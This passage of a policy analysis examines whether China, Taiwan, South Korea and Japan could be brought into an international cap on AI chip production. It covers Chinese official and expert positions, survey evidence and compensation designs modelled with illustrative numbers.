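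At the conference where Beijing released the plan, Premier Li Qiang listed a shortage of AI chips among the obstacles to progress and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three months later, the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other technologies under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. A cap would conflict with this policy by requiring the party to slow the industry.

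In 2026 Xi has continued to call for control over AI while promoting Chinese leadership in it. In September, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). That same weekend, Trump rejected a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced models. Amodei had conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. In November, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control.

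Some Chinese statements are more promising. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several, though MIRI chose statements that help its case for an international agreement. In one from 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition" between countries could end in an obvious disaster that nobody had prevented. Ding offered to discuss "robust rules" through the United Nations but did not propose limiting chips. A government can also sincerely fear an AI race while blaming American export controls for it.

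His preference for the United Nations also fits poorly with the two-member council in MIRI's draft agreement. In the white paper, Beijing rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by blocs of countries. But Beijing may be more flexible when it is one of the two countries making the rules. In September 2024, about 60 governments at a summit in Seoul endorsed a non-binding text on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed to the same principle with Biden.

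### Whether Taiwan is a condition

Xinhua's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen reports Xi's requests on AI and Taiwan one after the other, without linking them. But Xi told the United States to avoid "major disruptions to China-U.S. relations" over Taiwan, and cooperation on AI is part of those relations. This leaves Beijing free to suspend AI talks in a crisis over Taiwan without having threatened to do so beforehand.

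Beijing has been more explicit about nuclear talks. When the foreign ministry halted them in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, its spokesman said Washington must "respect China's core interests" and create the conditions for dialogue before the talks could continue. AI talks could also become tied to Taiwan. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which handles nuclear weapons, is also formally responsible for AI. If that department negotiated a chip cap, it would have a recent precedent for stopping talks over Taiwan. But the current AI dialogue grew partly out of trade consultations, which Beijing has been less willing to interrupt.

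When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named four "red lines" that the United States must not cross, including Taiwan and China's right to development. An American guarantee to Taipei could cross the red line on Taiwan. Beijing could also argue that a cap on its chip output crossed the one on development, even if Taiwan got no guarantee. But the same meeting produced the agreement on nuclear weapons, so the red lines do not rule out every agreement on AI.

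Official refusals are also bargaining positions, since Beijing has an incentive to overstate the harm a guarantee would do. Its silence on protection for Taiwan in exchange for a chip cap is just as hard to interpret, because nobody has offered Taiwan that deal and Beijing has had no occasion to reject it.

### Experts who want to keep talking

Chinese specialists often discuss AI with Americans in "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings between experts and former officials who may later brief their governments. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that these talks have quietly continued despite growing tension. They cover loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks. Semiconductors were also among the subjects of a four-day meeting in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China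 Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

Several of these specialists think the two governments can work together on AI risk despite their other disagreements. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS argues that the question is where they should cooperate, and suggests starting with misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes the first government talks on AI in 2024 as a cautious but meaningful step. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, warns that the chance to cooperate is shrinking as AI spreads into weapons and nuclear decision-making. Officials sometimes use similar language. After Trump's visit in May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on the two countries to work together as leading AI powers, according to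 Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*.

These are easier subjects than a chip cap. Washington and Beijing could warn each other about a terrorist's use of AI without cutting chip production or needing the consent of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, the expert proposal that drew attention just before the September summit, would also restrict how armed forces use AI. It does not set nuclear-style limits on quantities, although news reports described it as calling for "nuclear-style safeguards". It presents one American and one Chinese perspective, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre have run since 2019.

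Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and an agreed definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments would mean the same thing by it. The proposals, as Baptista and Chen describe them, don't limit chips or mention Taiwan or American allies. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

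Chinese officials may not use the hotline even if experts agree on it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military crisis line, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

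A few Chinese scientists have come closer to endorsing the kind of monitoring a cap would need. In 2023, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua, joined Western researchers near Oxford in signing a statement that urged governments to monitor large data centres and require the registration of powerful models. The signatories did not ask for a cap, though knowing where the chips are would help inspectors enforce one.

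People who attend such meetings already favour dialogue, and Beijing can discourage those whose views it dislikes from going. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the survival of Brookings' own dialogue to mutual interest rather than trust. Not all the Chinese participants think AI can be kept separate from politics. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's security centre, complained in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were damaging joint work on AI risks.

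### Experts who see chip limits as containment

Chinese commentators are much more hostile when Taiwan restricts chips at Washington's request. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Taipei was considering a ban on sales of powerful AI chips to any customer in mainland China, as part of its trade talks with the United States. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quotes Li Yong, a trade specialist at the China Society for WTO Studies. He accused Taiwan's government of currying favour with Washington and predicted that the ban would hollow out the island's industry without holding back the mainland. Other mainland observers likened the plan to January's investment deal between Washington and Taipei, which they called unequal.

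If Taipei accepted a cap in return for American protection, Beijing could describe it in almost the same words as the planned ban. But the ban would affect only mainland buyers, while a cap would also restrict sales to Americans and would have China's agreement. A worldwide limit on accelerators could also cost Taiwan far more than the ban, because mainland customers provided only 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

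Global Times generally quotes experts who support the official line, so Li's comments are better evidence of how Beijing wants the paper's readers to see the ban than of what Chinese trade specialists think in private. Beijing had also taken some action over the earlier controls. Taipei put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025, and the next month China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese entities.

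A Chinese expert might support a hotline with Washington and still regard a cap on AI chips as containment. Beijing likewise wants talks on AI safety but argues that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

### What surveys find about Taiwan

Two surveys appear to disagree about whether the Chinese public would support a war over Taiwan. Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li conducted the first for *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (2023), and the US-based Carter Center and Emory University published the second in 2025.

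| Survey | Sample | What people judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li | 1,824 people, 2020–21 | A war to take Taiwan entirely | 55% | 33% |
| Liu and Li | The same people | Separate political systems, not necessarily ending in unification | 22% | 71% |
| Carter Center and Emory | About 2,200 people | A statement that force should not be used "under any circumstances" | 55% | 25% |

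A majority accepted war in one survey but rejected any use of force in the other, partly because of how the questions were worded. Liu and Li asked about several policies separately, so people could accept more than one. Milder choices, such as economic sanctions or waiting until conditions were right, were about as popular as war. Only around 1% insisted on full-scale war, rejecting every other option.

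People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Suppose 45% of the public would accept a war, 45% would reject any use of force, and the remaining 10% would agree with either statement. Each statement would get 55% support without anyone changing their mind. The two surveys also used different samples, and Liu and Li finished theirs before Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how badly a war of conquest could go.

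Fear of giving a politically wrong answer affects surveys in China as well. When researchers ask Chinese people directly whether they support the Communist Party, over 90% say yes, but support falls to between 50% and 70% when the survey method hides individual answers. The safe answer to questions about Taiwan is less obvious, because the government prefers "peaceful reunification" but refuses to rule out force. Anyone who rejected force "under any circumstances" was contradicting official policy, so caution alone probably doesn't explain the Carter Center's result.

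Neither survey asked about an American guarantee to Taiwan or an agreement on AI. The most relevant result is probably that 71% rejected separate political systems without a definite prospect of unification. Those respondents might oppose a guarantee because it could make the separation permanent, even if they did not want a war.

### How far opinion binds Beijing

Chinese leaders have some reason to worry about looking weak, even though they don't face competitive national elections and control much of what the public hears about foreign policy. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this with survey experiments about China's territorial disputes in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague, tough language even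 when no action followed, and of restraint that the government justified by promising success later.

Beijing could probably defend a cap at home as a way to gain time, provided it had not publicly promised to reject one. Washington therefore has a reason to sound out Chinese officials privately before announcing any guarantee to Taiwan, because the announcement could provoke a public ultimatum that would make a compromise harder for Beijing to explain.

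No published survey seems to cover Chinese public opinion on a cap on AI chips. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues ran the closest one in April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Of their 566 respondents, who were not a representative sample of the country, about 27% supported such a pause and 91% wanted every large model to follow an ethics and safety framework.

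The Chinese public also shows little sign of general alarm about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population, so the true figure may be lower. Still, China's leaders do not seem to be under much public pressure to slow AI down, so a decision to join a cap would have to depend mainly on their own view of the risks and of China's position in the AI race.

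## Ways to pay the producers without losing China

In the bargaining model's worked example, Taipei needed four units of new guarantee to accept a cap, but Beijing would tolerate only three. Washington could close a gap like that by replacing some of the guarantee with other benefits for the producers, or by giving Beijing something in return. Research on AI treaties has mostly considered other incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023. Its list of the incentives they offered states includes joint research, a share in the benefits of AI, and trade, but not security guarantees.

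### Money and production permits

Cash or better access to the American market would raise m, the model's term for other compensation, so a producer would need a smaller security guarantee. But both are easy to take back, since Congress would have to vote for the cash, probably every year, and a later president could raise tariffs again. Beijing would also object to any official agreement with Taipei, as it did to the January 2026 trade deal. Private contracts might avoid that problem because no government would have to sign anything with Taipei. For example, American cloud companies could commit to buying a fixed amount of TSMC's capacity for ten years, for accelerators or other processors.

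The cap itself might pay the producers something, because scarcity raises prices. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, and Japanese carmakers earned more on each car by raising prices and shipping more expensive models. If a chip cap cut sales of accelerators by 20% and the shortage raised their price by 30%, revenue would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. In the model, the higher price lowers c, the cost of the cap to the producer.

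Whoever holds the production permits would collect much of the extra money. If the agreement gave them to chip designers, Nvidia could keep most of the gain. If it gave them to the factories, TSMC could charge Nvidia more for each wafer, and SK Hynix and Samsung could charge more for memory if they held permits too.

Higher prices could not cover the producers' whole loss under a tight cap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If a cap froze output at the 2026 level, Nvidia would have to sell computing power in 2028 for over four times its uncapped price to earn the same revenue. American cloud companies would pay most of the increase and lobby against it. High prices would also reward smugglers and anyone making chips outside the cap. Money also cannot replace whatever protection Taiwan's chip industry gives it against invasion, so Taipei would probably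 still want security guarantees as part of its compensation.

Washington could also reserve a share of the capped chips for the producers' own use. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 accelerators, so Seoul evidently wants computing power as well as sales. But any chips reserved for South Korea would reduce another country's allowance, most likely America's or China's.

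### Repeating old promises

On 21 September 2026, three days before Xi's visit to the White House, Secretary of State Marco Rubio met the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US stresses backing for Japan, Korea and Taiwan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, their joint statement repeated America's "ironclad commitments" to defend both countries, including with nuclear weapons, and supported a role for Taiwan in suitable international organisations. Xi still visited, and the US and China announced their AI dialogue. Pledges like these seem to harm Beijing very little.

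They usually do the ally little good either, but they may be worth more to an ally that has begun to doubt them. In August Trump abruptly cut back military drills with South Korea, calling the drills hostile to North Korea. Washington then cancelled another exercise there, citing the war with Iran. *Trump's Kim gambit deepens doubts over US reliability* (Geddie, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only American aircraft carrier based in Asia had also left for the Middle East. Washington could therefore offer its allies something of value just by restoring what it had withdrawn. Trump might object, since he wants talks with Kim Jong Un. Seoul might also wonder how long the restored drills would last.

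Congress could make old promises harder to break by writing them into law. Focus Taiwan's *Calls for Six Assurances law after Trump Taiwan arms comments* (2026) reported calls in February to do this for the assurances Washington gave Taipei in 1982. Beijing would probably treat such a law as a new commitment, though, even if it only repeated the old assurances.

Washington could instead charge its allies less for the protection they already have. Japan is negotiating how much it will pay towards American bases on its soil, and a senior Japanese official told Geddie and colleagues that the government was bracing for a sudden, steep demand from Trump. A promise to hold the bill steady while the cap lasted would raise m without adding to s, the new guarantee.

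South Korea has a similar worry about the $350 billion it agreed to invest in the United States under a 2025 trade deal. One opposition lawmaker warned in September that the terms could leave the country carrying too much financial risk, The Straits Times reported. Washington could offer better terms, but American taxpayers or investors would then bear more of the cost. Either ally might also resent having to accept a cap to avoid a demand that Washington had not yet made.

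### Guarantees with limits

A commitment confined to North Korea would lower h, the harm to China from each unit of guarantee. Washington could offer Seoul more interceptors and ammunition, and promise not to use them in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon would dislike this promise, because American commanders would want to keep the option of moving equipment from Korea in a crisis. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said on a visit to Asia in August that working with allies on combat readiness along the island chain from Japan to the Philippines was a priority.

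Beijing might not believe a US promise not to use the full range of its military equipment. It never accepted that the THAAD radar in South Korea would monitor only North Korea. Washington would do better to choose equipment that cannot reach or observe Chinese forces.

For Taiwan, the equivalent would be mines, short-range air defences and other weapons useful mainly against an invasion. Beijing would still protest. Taipei Times' *US shrugs off potential breach of 'assurances'* quotes Zhang Han, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, as opposing "any form of military ties" between the United States and Taiwan. So if Beijing minded defensive weapons less, only its actions would show it.

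Defensive weapons may also be worth less to Taipei. Mines could sink an invasion fleet, but they could not bring fuel through a blockade, and Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. Defensive weapons might still make a deal easier. Suppose each unit is worth 1.5 to Taipei instead of 2, but harms China by 1 instead of 2. Taipei would need 5⅓ units instead of 4 to make up for a loss of 8. The total harm to China would be 5⅓, less than the 6 it gains from the cap.

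Washington could also offer a guarantee that ended when the cap did. The producer would then have a reason to keep to the cap, and Beijing might find a temporary commitment easier to accept. But China could then end Taiwan's guarantee by abandoning the cap, so the guarantee would have to end if Taiwan left and continue if China did.

| Who leaves the cap | What should happen to the guarantee | Remaining problem |
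|---|---|---|
| The producer | It lapses after a notice period | Washington may not want to abandon Taiwan over chips, so Taipei may not believe the threat |
| China | It continues | The time limit reassures Beijing less, because it cannot end the guarantee by leaving |
| The United States | It continues for a fixed period | A president who abandons the cap may abandon the guarantee too |

Arms sales are harder to make temporary, since Taiwan would keep any missiles it had already received. This design is better suited to deployments of American forces and to promises.

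### Reassuring Beijing about Taiwan

Washington could offset a guarantee by telling Beijing what it would not use the guarantee to do. At a minimum, it could repeat that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, as Trump told Xi again in Shenzhen. Beijing wants more. In 2023 Xi asked Biden to denounce independence clearly, and Washington refused, according to The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand*.

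The same article reports that Japan and Taiwan were worried before the September summit. Tokyo wanted Trump to keep the established wording on Taiwan. Two senior lawmakers from Japan's ruling party said their biggest fear was that he would soften it in return for Chinese purchases of American goods. Officials and analysts in all three capitals thought that even a subtle change might embolden Beijing. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had said after the May summit that the island would not be sacrificed or traded.

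These fears point to a serious objection to the whole approach, which is that Washington would promise Taipei safety in return for the cap and then offer Beijing a concession that made Taipei less safe. At worst, Taipei would have limited its main industry and ended up no better protected than before.

The model shows when the objection is decisive. Suppose a reassurance is worth x to China and costs the producer y. China would then tolerate x/h more units of guarantee, but the producer would need y/a more, where a is the value of each unit to the producer. The reassurance brings a deal closer only if:

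x/h > y/a

In the worked example, a and h are both 2, so a reassurance helps only if Beijing gains more from it than Taipei loses. If Beijing gains 2 and Taipei loses 2, Beijing's limit rises from three units to four, but Taipei's requirement rises from four to five, so the gap stays at one unit. If Tokyo also felt less safe and wanted compensation, the gap would widen.

Some reassurances could pass this test because they rule out things that Beijing fears and Taipei doesn't expect to get. Washington could promise not to build bases or put nuclear weapons in Taiwan. The 1922 limits on Pacific bases and South Korea's "three noes" were similar concessions. A US statement opposing Taiwanese independence looks much less promising. Taipei has announced no plan to declare independence, but it would still lose some diplomatic support, and Beijing might use the statement to argue that Washington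 had accepted its claim to the island.

### Fewer weapons for a smaller threat

Washington could also reduce its arms sales to Taiwan as China reduced the forces facing the island. In the model, a Chinese withdrawal would make Taipei safer without any new American guarantee, so Taipei would need less s. In October 2002, at President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas, Jiang Zemin suggested that China might freeze or reduce its missiles opposite Taiwan if the United States restrained its arms sales. Bush did not take up the offer.

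The two halves of such an exchange are hard to match. China could drive mobile missiles back to the coast in days, while Taiwan waits years for an air-defence system it has ordered. The United States could have the weapons built and stored elsewhere, ready to send if Chinese forces returned, but it might not be able to deliver them once a blockade had begun. Limits on landing ships would be safer for Taiwan because China would need years to replace scrapped ones, but China would be less willing to accept them for the same reason.

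Negotiating arms limits with Beijing would also conflict with the Six Assurances. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. affirms commitments amid Trump's remarks on Taiwan arms sales* (2026) treats them as including a pledge not to consult Beijing on arms sales. When Trump said in May that he would discuss the sales with Xi, a State Department spokesperson would not say whether this broke the pledge, saying only that the assurances still guided American policy.

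In June, Michael DeSombre, the department's top diplomat for East Asia, went further and told a congressional hearing that the decision on the $14 billion package did not depend on talks with Beijing, although Trump had said that it did. According to The Straits Times' *Senior US diplomat says Taiwan arms sale does not hinge on China*, DeSombre added that China always raises arms sales and that listening to it does not break the assurances. It would be much harder to argue that a formal limit agreed with Beijing does not break them.

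Washington could avoid negotiating by announcing that it would sell fewer arms to Taiwan if China kept fewer forces nearby. Reagan's 1982 memo already linked the two. Beijing could then respond or not, and Washington could say it had consulted nobody. But Taipei would have to trust American officials to judge the threat honestly, even when a president wanted a good summit with Beijing.

### Relief from export controls

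Export-control relief would raise p, the payment to China, without directly affecting Taiwan's security. But Washington is now tightening controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

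That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens controls on chip factories and packaging companies. Officials will judge applications for the data centres case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Washington could therefore ease the rule without a new law by approving more licences.

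The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of the total would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, not far below Huawei's likely output this year.

It is less clear how much Beijing would give up to get that access back. Export controls hardly came up at the September summit, although Xi had raised them regularly with Biden. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) suggests Beijing has become more confident in its own chips. It cites a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% this year, though IDC's first-half figure for Nvidia alone was higher.

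The new rule seems to have disturbed that calm. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing may have adapted to the old restrictions and still fear new ones. If so, a promise to add no more might win almost as much cooperation from China as lifting some, and would give it nothing new.

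Relief also differs in how much China could keep if it later left the cap.

| Form of relief | What China would keep after leaving | Who else would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power abroad | The models it had already trained | Data-centre owners, many in Southeast Asia |
| Finished accelerators | The chips, until they wore out | Nvidia, TSMC and memory makers |
| Chipmaking machines | The ability to make more chips for many years | Japanese and Dutch toolmakers |

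Rented computing power is the safest thing to offer China, because foreign governments could cut it off as soon as China broke the agreement. Chipmaking machines are the most dangerous, even though selling them would also compensate Japan.

Washington could grant relief for a year at a time and renew it while China complied. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) used similar terms when it suspended a control on companies affiliated with blacklisted Chinese firms until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension. Annual renewal would protect Washington if China cheated, but Beijing would value the relief less because Washington might change its mind each year.

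Many Americans would oppose any relief. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to Beijing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025) that easy access to advanced chips would only help the Chinese army. Matthew Pottinger, who advised Trump on China in his first term, complained that an earlier easing of limits on chip sales had risked a strategic advantage for the sake of Nvidia's profits.

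Congress could also stop the president from delivering what he promised. The House has passed a bill to control remote access, and proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Another proposal would force Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Japanese toolmakers would then lose some of their Chinese sales, and Japan would want more in return for agreeing to a cap. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the shift in Washington could strain the friendlier relations with Beijing.

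### A quota China could call fair

Beijing is unlikely to accept a cap that freezes its output at about a twentieth of Nvidia's. Washington could let China's quota grow while everyone else's stayed flat, which would raise b, China's net gain from the cap. Suppose the rest of the world is allowed to make 100 units of computing power a year, while China's quota starts at 5 in 2026 and rises by 5 each year until it reaches 25 in 2030. If chips last four years, China would own about 70 units of Chinese-made chips at the end of 2030, compared with 400 made elsewhere. By the end of 2033 it would own 100, and the total made elsewhere would still be 400.

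US officials would probably see a quota of 25 as generous, while Chinese officials would probably find it stingy. China's share would be well below the 60% that Japan accepted in 1922, and the quota would be less than half of what Huawei might make in 2030 on Epoch AI's optimistic projection. But on a less favourable projection, Huawei would make only 4 units in 2028, when the quota would allow 15. China could fill some of the difference with imported chips, an early gain that wouldn't depend on new Chinese factories.

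In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a limit on exports of certain chips to China and Macau. A company may send them no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from American customers. An import allowance under a cap could use similar wording, though a Chinese negotiator would surely notice that Washington chose the ratio by itself.

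Inspectors would have to check compliance with the quota inside Chinese factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. They add that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres with existing methods if governments let them in. China's experience with chemical inspections suggests that it might let them in. The greater danger is that China would stay in the agreement while its quota rose and leave once the quota reached its maximum. Requiring another year of clean inspections before each increase would delay China's exit but not remove the temptation to leave.

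Sharing the benefits of AI is a weaker incentive because it appeals mainly to countries without advanced AI of their own. China has its own models and wants to supply them to developing countries, which it can do outside a cap. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising of the incentives they reviewed. Trade might appeal to China more. Members could agree to admit each other's AI products if inspectors had approved them, which would keep foreign markets open to Chinese developers if China joined. Those developers already fear that Washington will ban their openly released models. But American companies would object to the competition, and security officials would object to the risk of spying.

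### Who agrees first, and who knows

Washington and Beijing could settle the ceiling and their own quotas before they approached the producers. Their talks would show how much China wanted a cap, so Washington could avoid offering Taipei so much that China would refuse to join. Beijing could also say that it had joined an agreement with Washington rather than one that rewarded Taiwan. The two governments could build on the 2026 summits, which produced the AI dialogue and a board to manage trade. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that they might build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade. For chips, an easy first step might be to exchange figures on how many accelerators each country makes.

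The producers would have reason to resent this. Tokyo and Taipei already fear that Trump will settle matters with Xi over their heads, and a finished bargain over their main industry would seem to confirm that fear. They would also gain leverage, because each could threaten to wreck an agreement that Trump and Xi had already announced. Beijing would feel cheated if Washington revealed a new guarantee to Taipei only after China had signed. Washington would need to consult the producers privately from the start and tell Beijing roughly what kinds of support the producers would receive.

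Another possibility is a guarantee from several powers, which might look less like an alliance against China. Security Council Resolution 255 was a weak promise of this sort. Ukraine's experience is more discouraging. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia, one of the guarantors, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The other two had promised to do very little beyond taking the matter to the Security Council.

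Taiwan would face the same problem if China were among its guarantors. Beijing would not sign anyway, because it regards the use of force against Taiwan as a domestic matter. If Japan, Australia and European countries joined the US guarantee, Taiwan would depend less on one US president, but Beijing would probably see each new guarantor as further harm. A joint guarantee might suit South Korea better, since China also wants to avoid a war there, though Beijing has a defence treaty with North Korea.

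A secret promise helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Moscow agreed to withdraw its missiles. When Dobrynin brought a letter setting out the bargain, Kennedy gave it back. The Jupiters were gone by the end of April 1963.

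Secrecy let President Kennedy trade away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without admitting that he had given up an ally's missiles under threat. Secrecy worked partly because the Jupiters were nearly obsolete and submarines could take over their role. It hurt the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because he could not tell his critics what he had won, and they removed him two years later. The Turkish government did not know that Washington had traded the missiles, and American officials denied the deal for years.

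In a similar deal over chips, Washington might privately promise Beijing never to send some weapons to Taiwan. This would lower h without a public change in American policy. But a chip cap must last for many years, and Washington could hardly enforce a promise it denied making or bind a later president to it. Xi may also want a success he can publicize at home. If the promise leaked, Taipei would learn that Washington had traded away part of Taiwan's protection without asking, and could leave the cap in response.

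Keeping the guarantee to Taipei secret would make even less sense. Presidents must notify Congress of large arms sales, and a promise of defence cannot deter Beijing unless Beijing knows about it.

### One package for three producers

Washington can combine the designs differently for each producer. The numbers in the package below are invented, as before. Taipei loses 8 from the cap, and here Seoul and Tokyo lose 2 each. If Washington compensated all three only with guarantees, Taipei would need four units, each of which would harm China by 2, and Seoul and Tokyo would need one unit each, each of which would harm China by 1. The total harm to China would be 10, more than its gain of 6.

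| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cap | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Recovered through higher chip prices | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other compensation | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| New guarantee | 1 unit, worth 2 | 1 unit, worth 2 | None |
| Harm to China | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taiwan's factories would hold production permits and recover part of their loss through higher prices. Long purchase contracts and lower tariffs would cover another part. Washington would then add one unit of mines and short-range air defences, which harm China by 1.5. The other 1 of harm in the table comes from Beijing's objection to any official arrangement with Taipei.

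The United States would give South Korea extra help against North Korea, using equipment that cannot observe or reach Chinese forces. If China objected even to that, the United States could offer South Korea easier investment terms instead.

Japan would get a steady bill for American bases, a restatement of the existing treaty, and renewed Chinese exports of yttrium and similar materials. Resuming those exports would be an unusually cheap way to pay Japan, since China earned almost nothing from them. But Beijing would have to give up a means of punishing Takaichi for her remark about Taiwan, a loss listed in the table as a harm of 0.5. It may refuse unless she retracts the remark.

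The total harm to China is 3.5, so if the cap is worth 6 to China, it gains 2.5 by joining. The next table shows how much the US would have to pay China if parts of the package went wrong, and if the cap were worth only 2 to China.

| What changes | Guarantee Taipei needs | Harm to China | Payment to China if the cap is worth 6 | Payment if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
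| Taipei gives the guarantee a 50% chance of lasting | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Chip prices do not rise | 2.5 | 5.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Both | 5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Adding a statement against Taiwanese independence would hardly help. Suppose it benefited Beijing by 1 and harmed Taipei by 1. To make up for that, Taipei would need another half unit of weapons, which would harm China by 0.75 and leave Beijing a net gain of 0.25. The statement would also alarm Tokyo, and compensating Tokyo could easily cancel that gain.

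Washington might be able to make a payment of 1.5 by offering licences for rented computing power and promising no further export controls. A payment of 7.5 would exceed the original value of the cap to China in the example. For that, Washington would probably have to offer chipmaking machines or large concessions on Taiwan, and Taipei would then want more protection.
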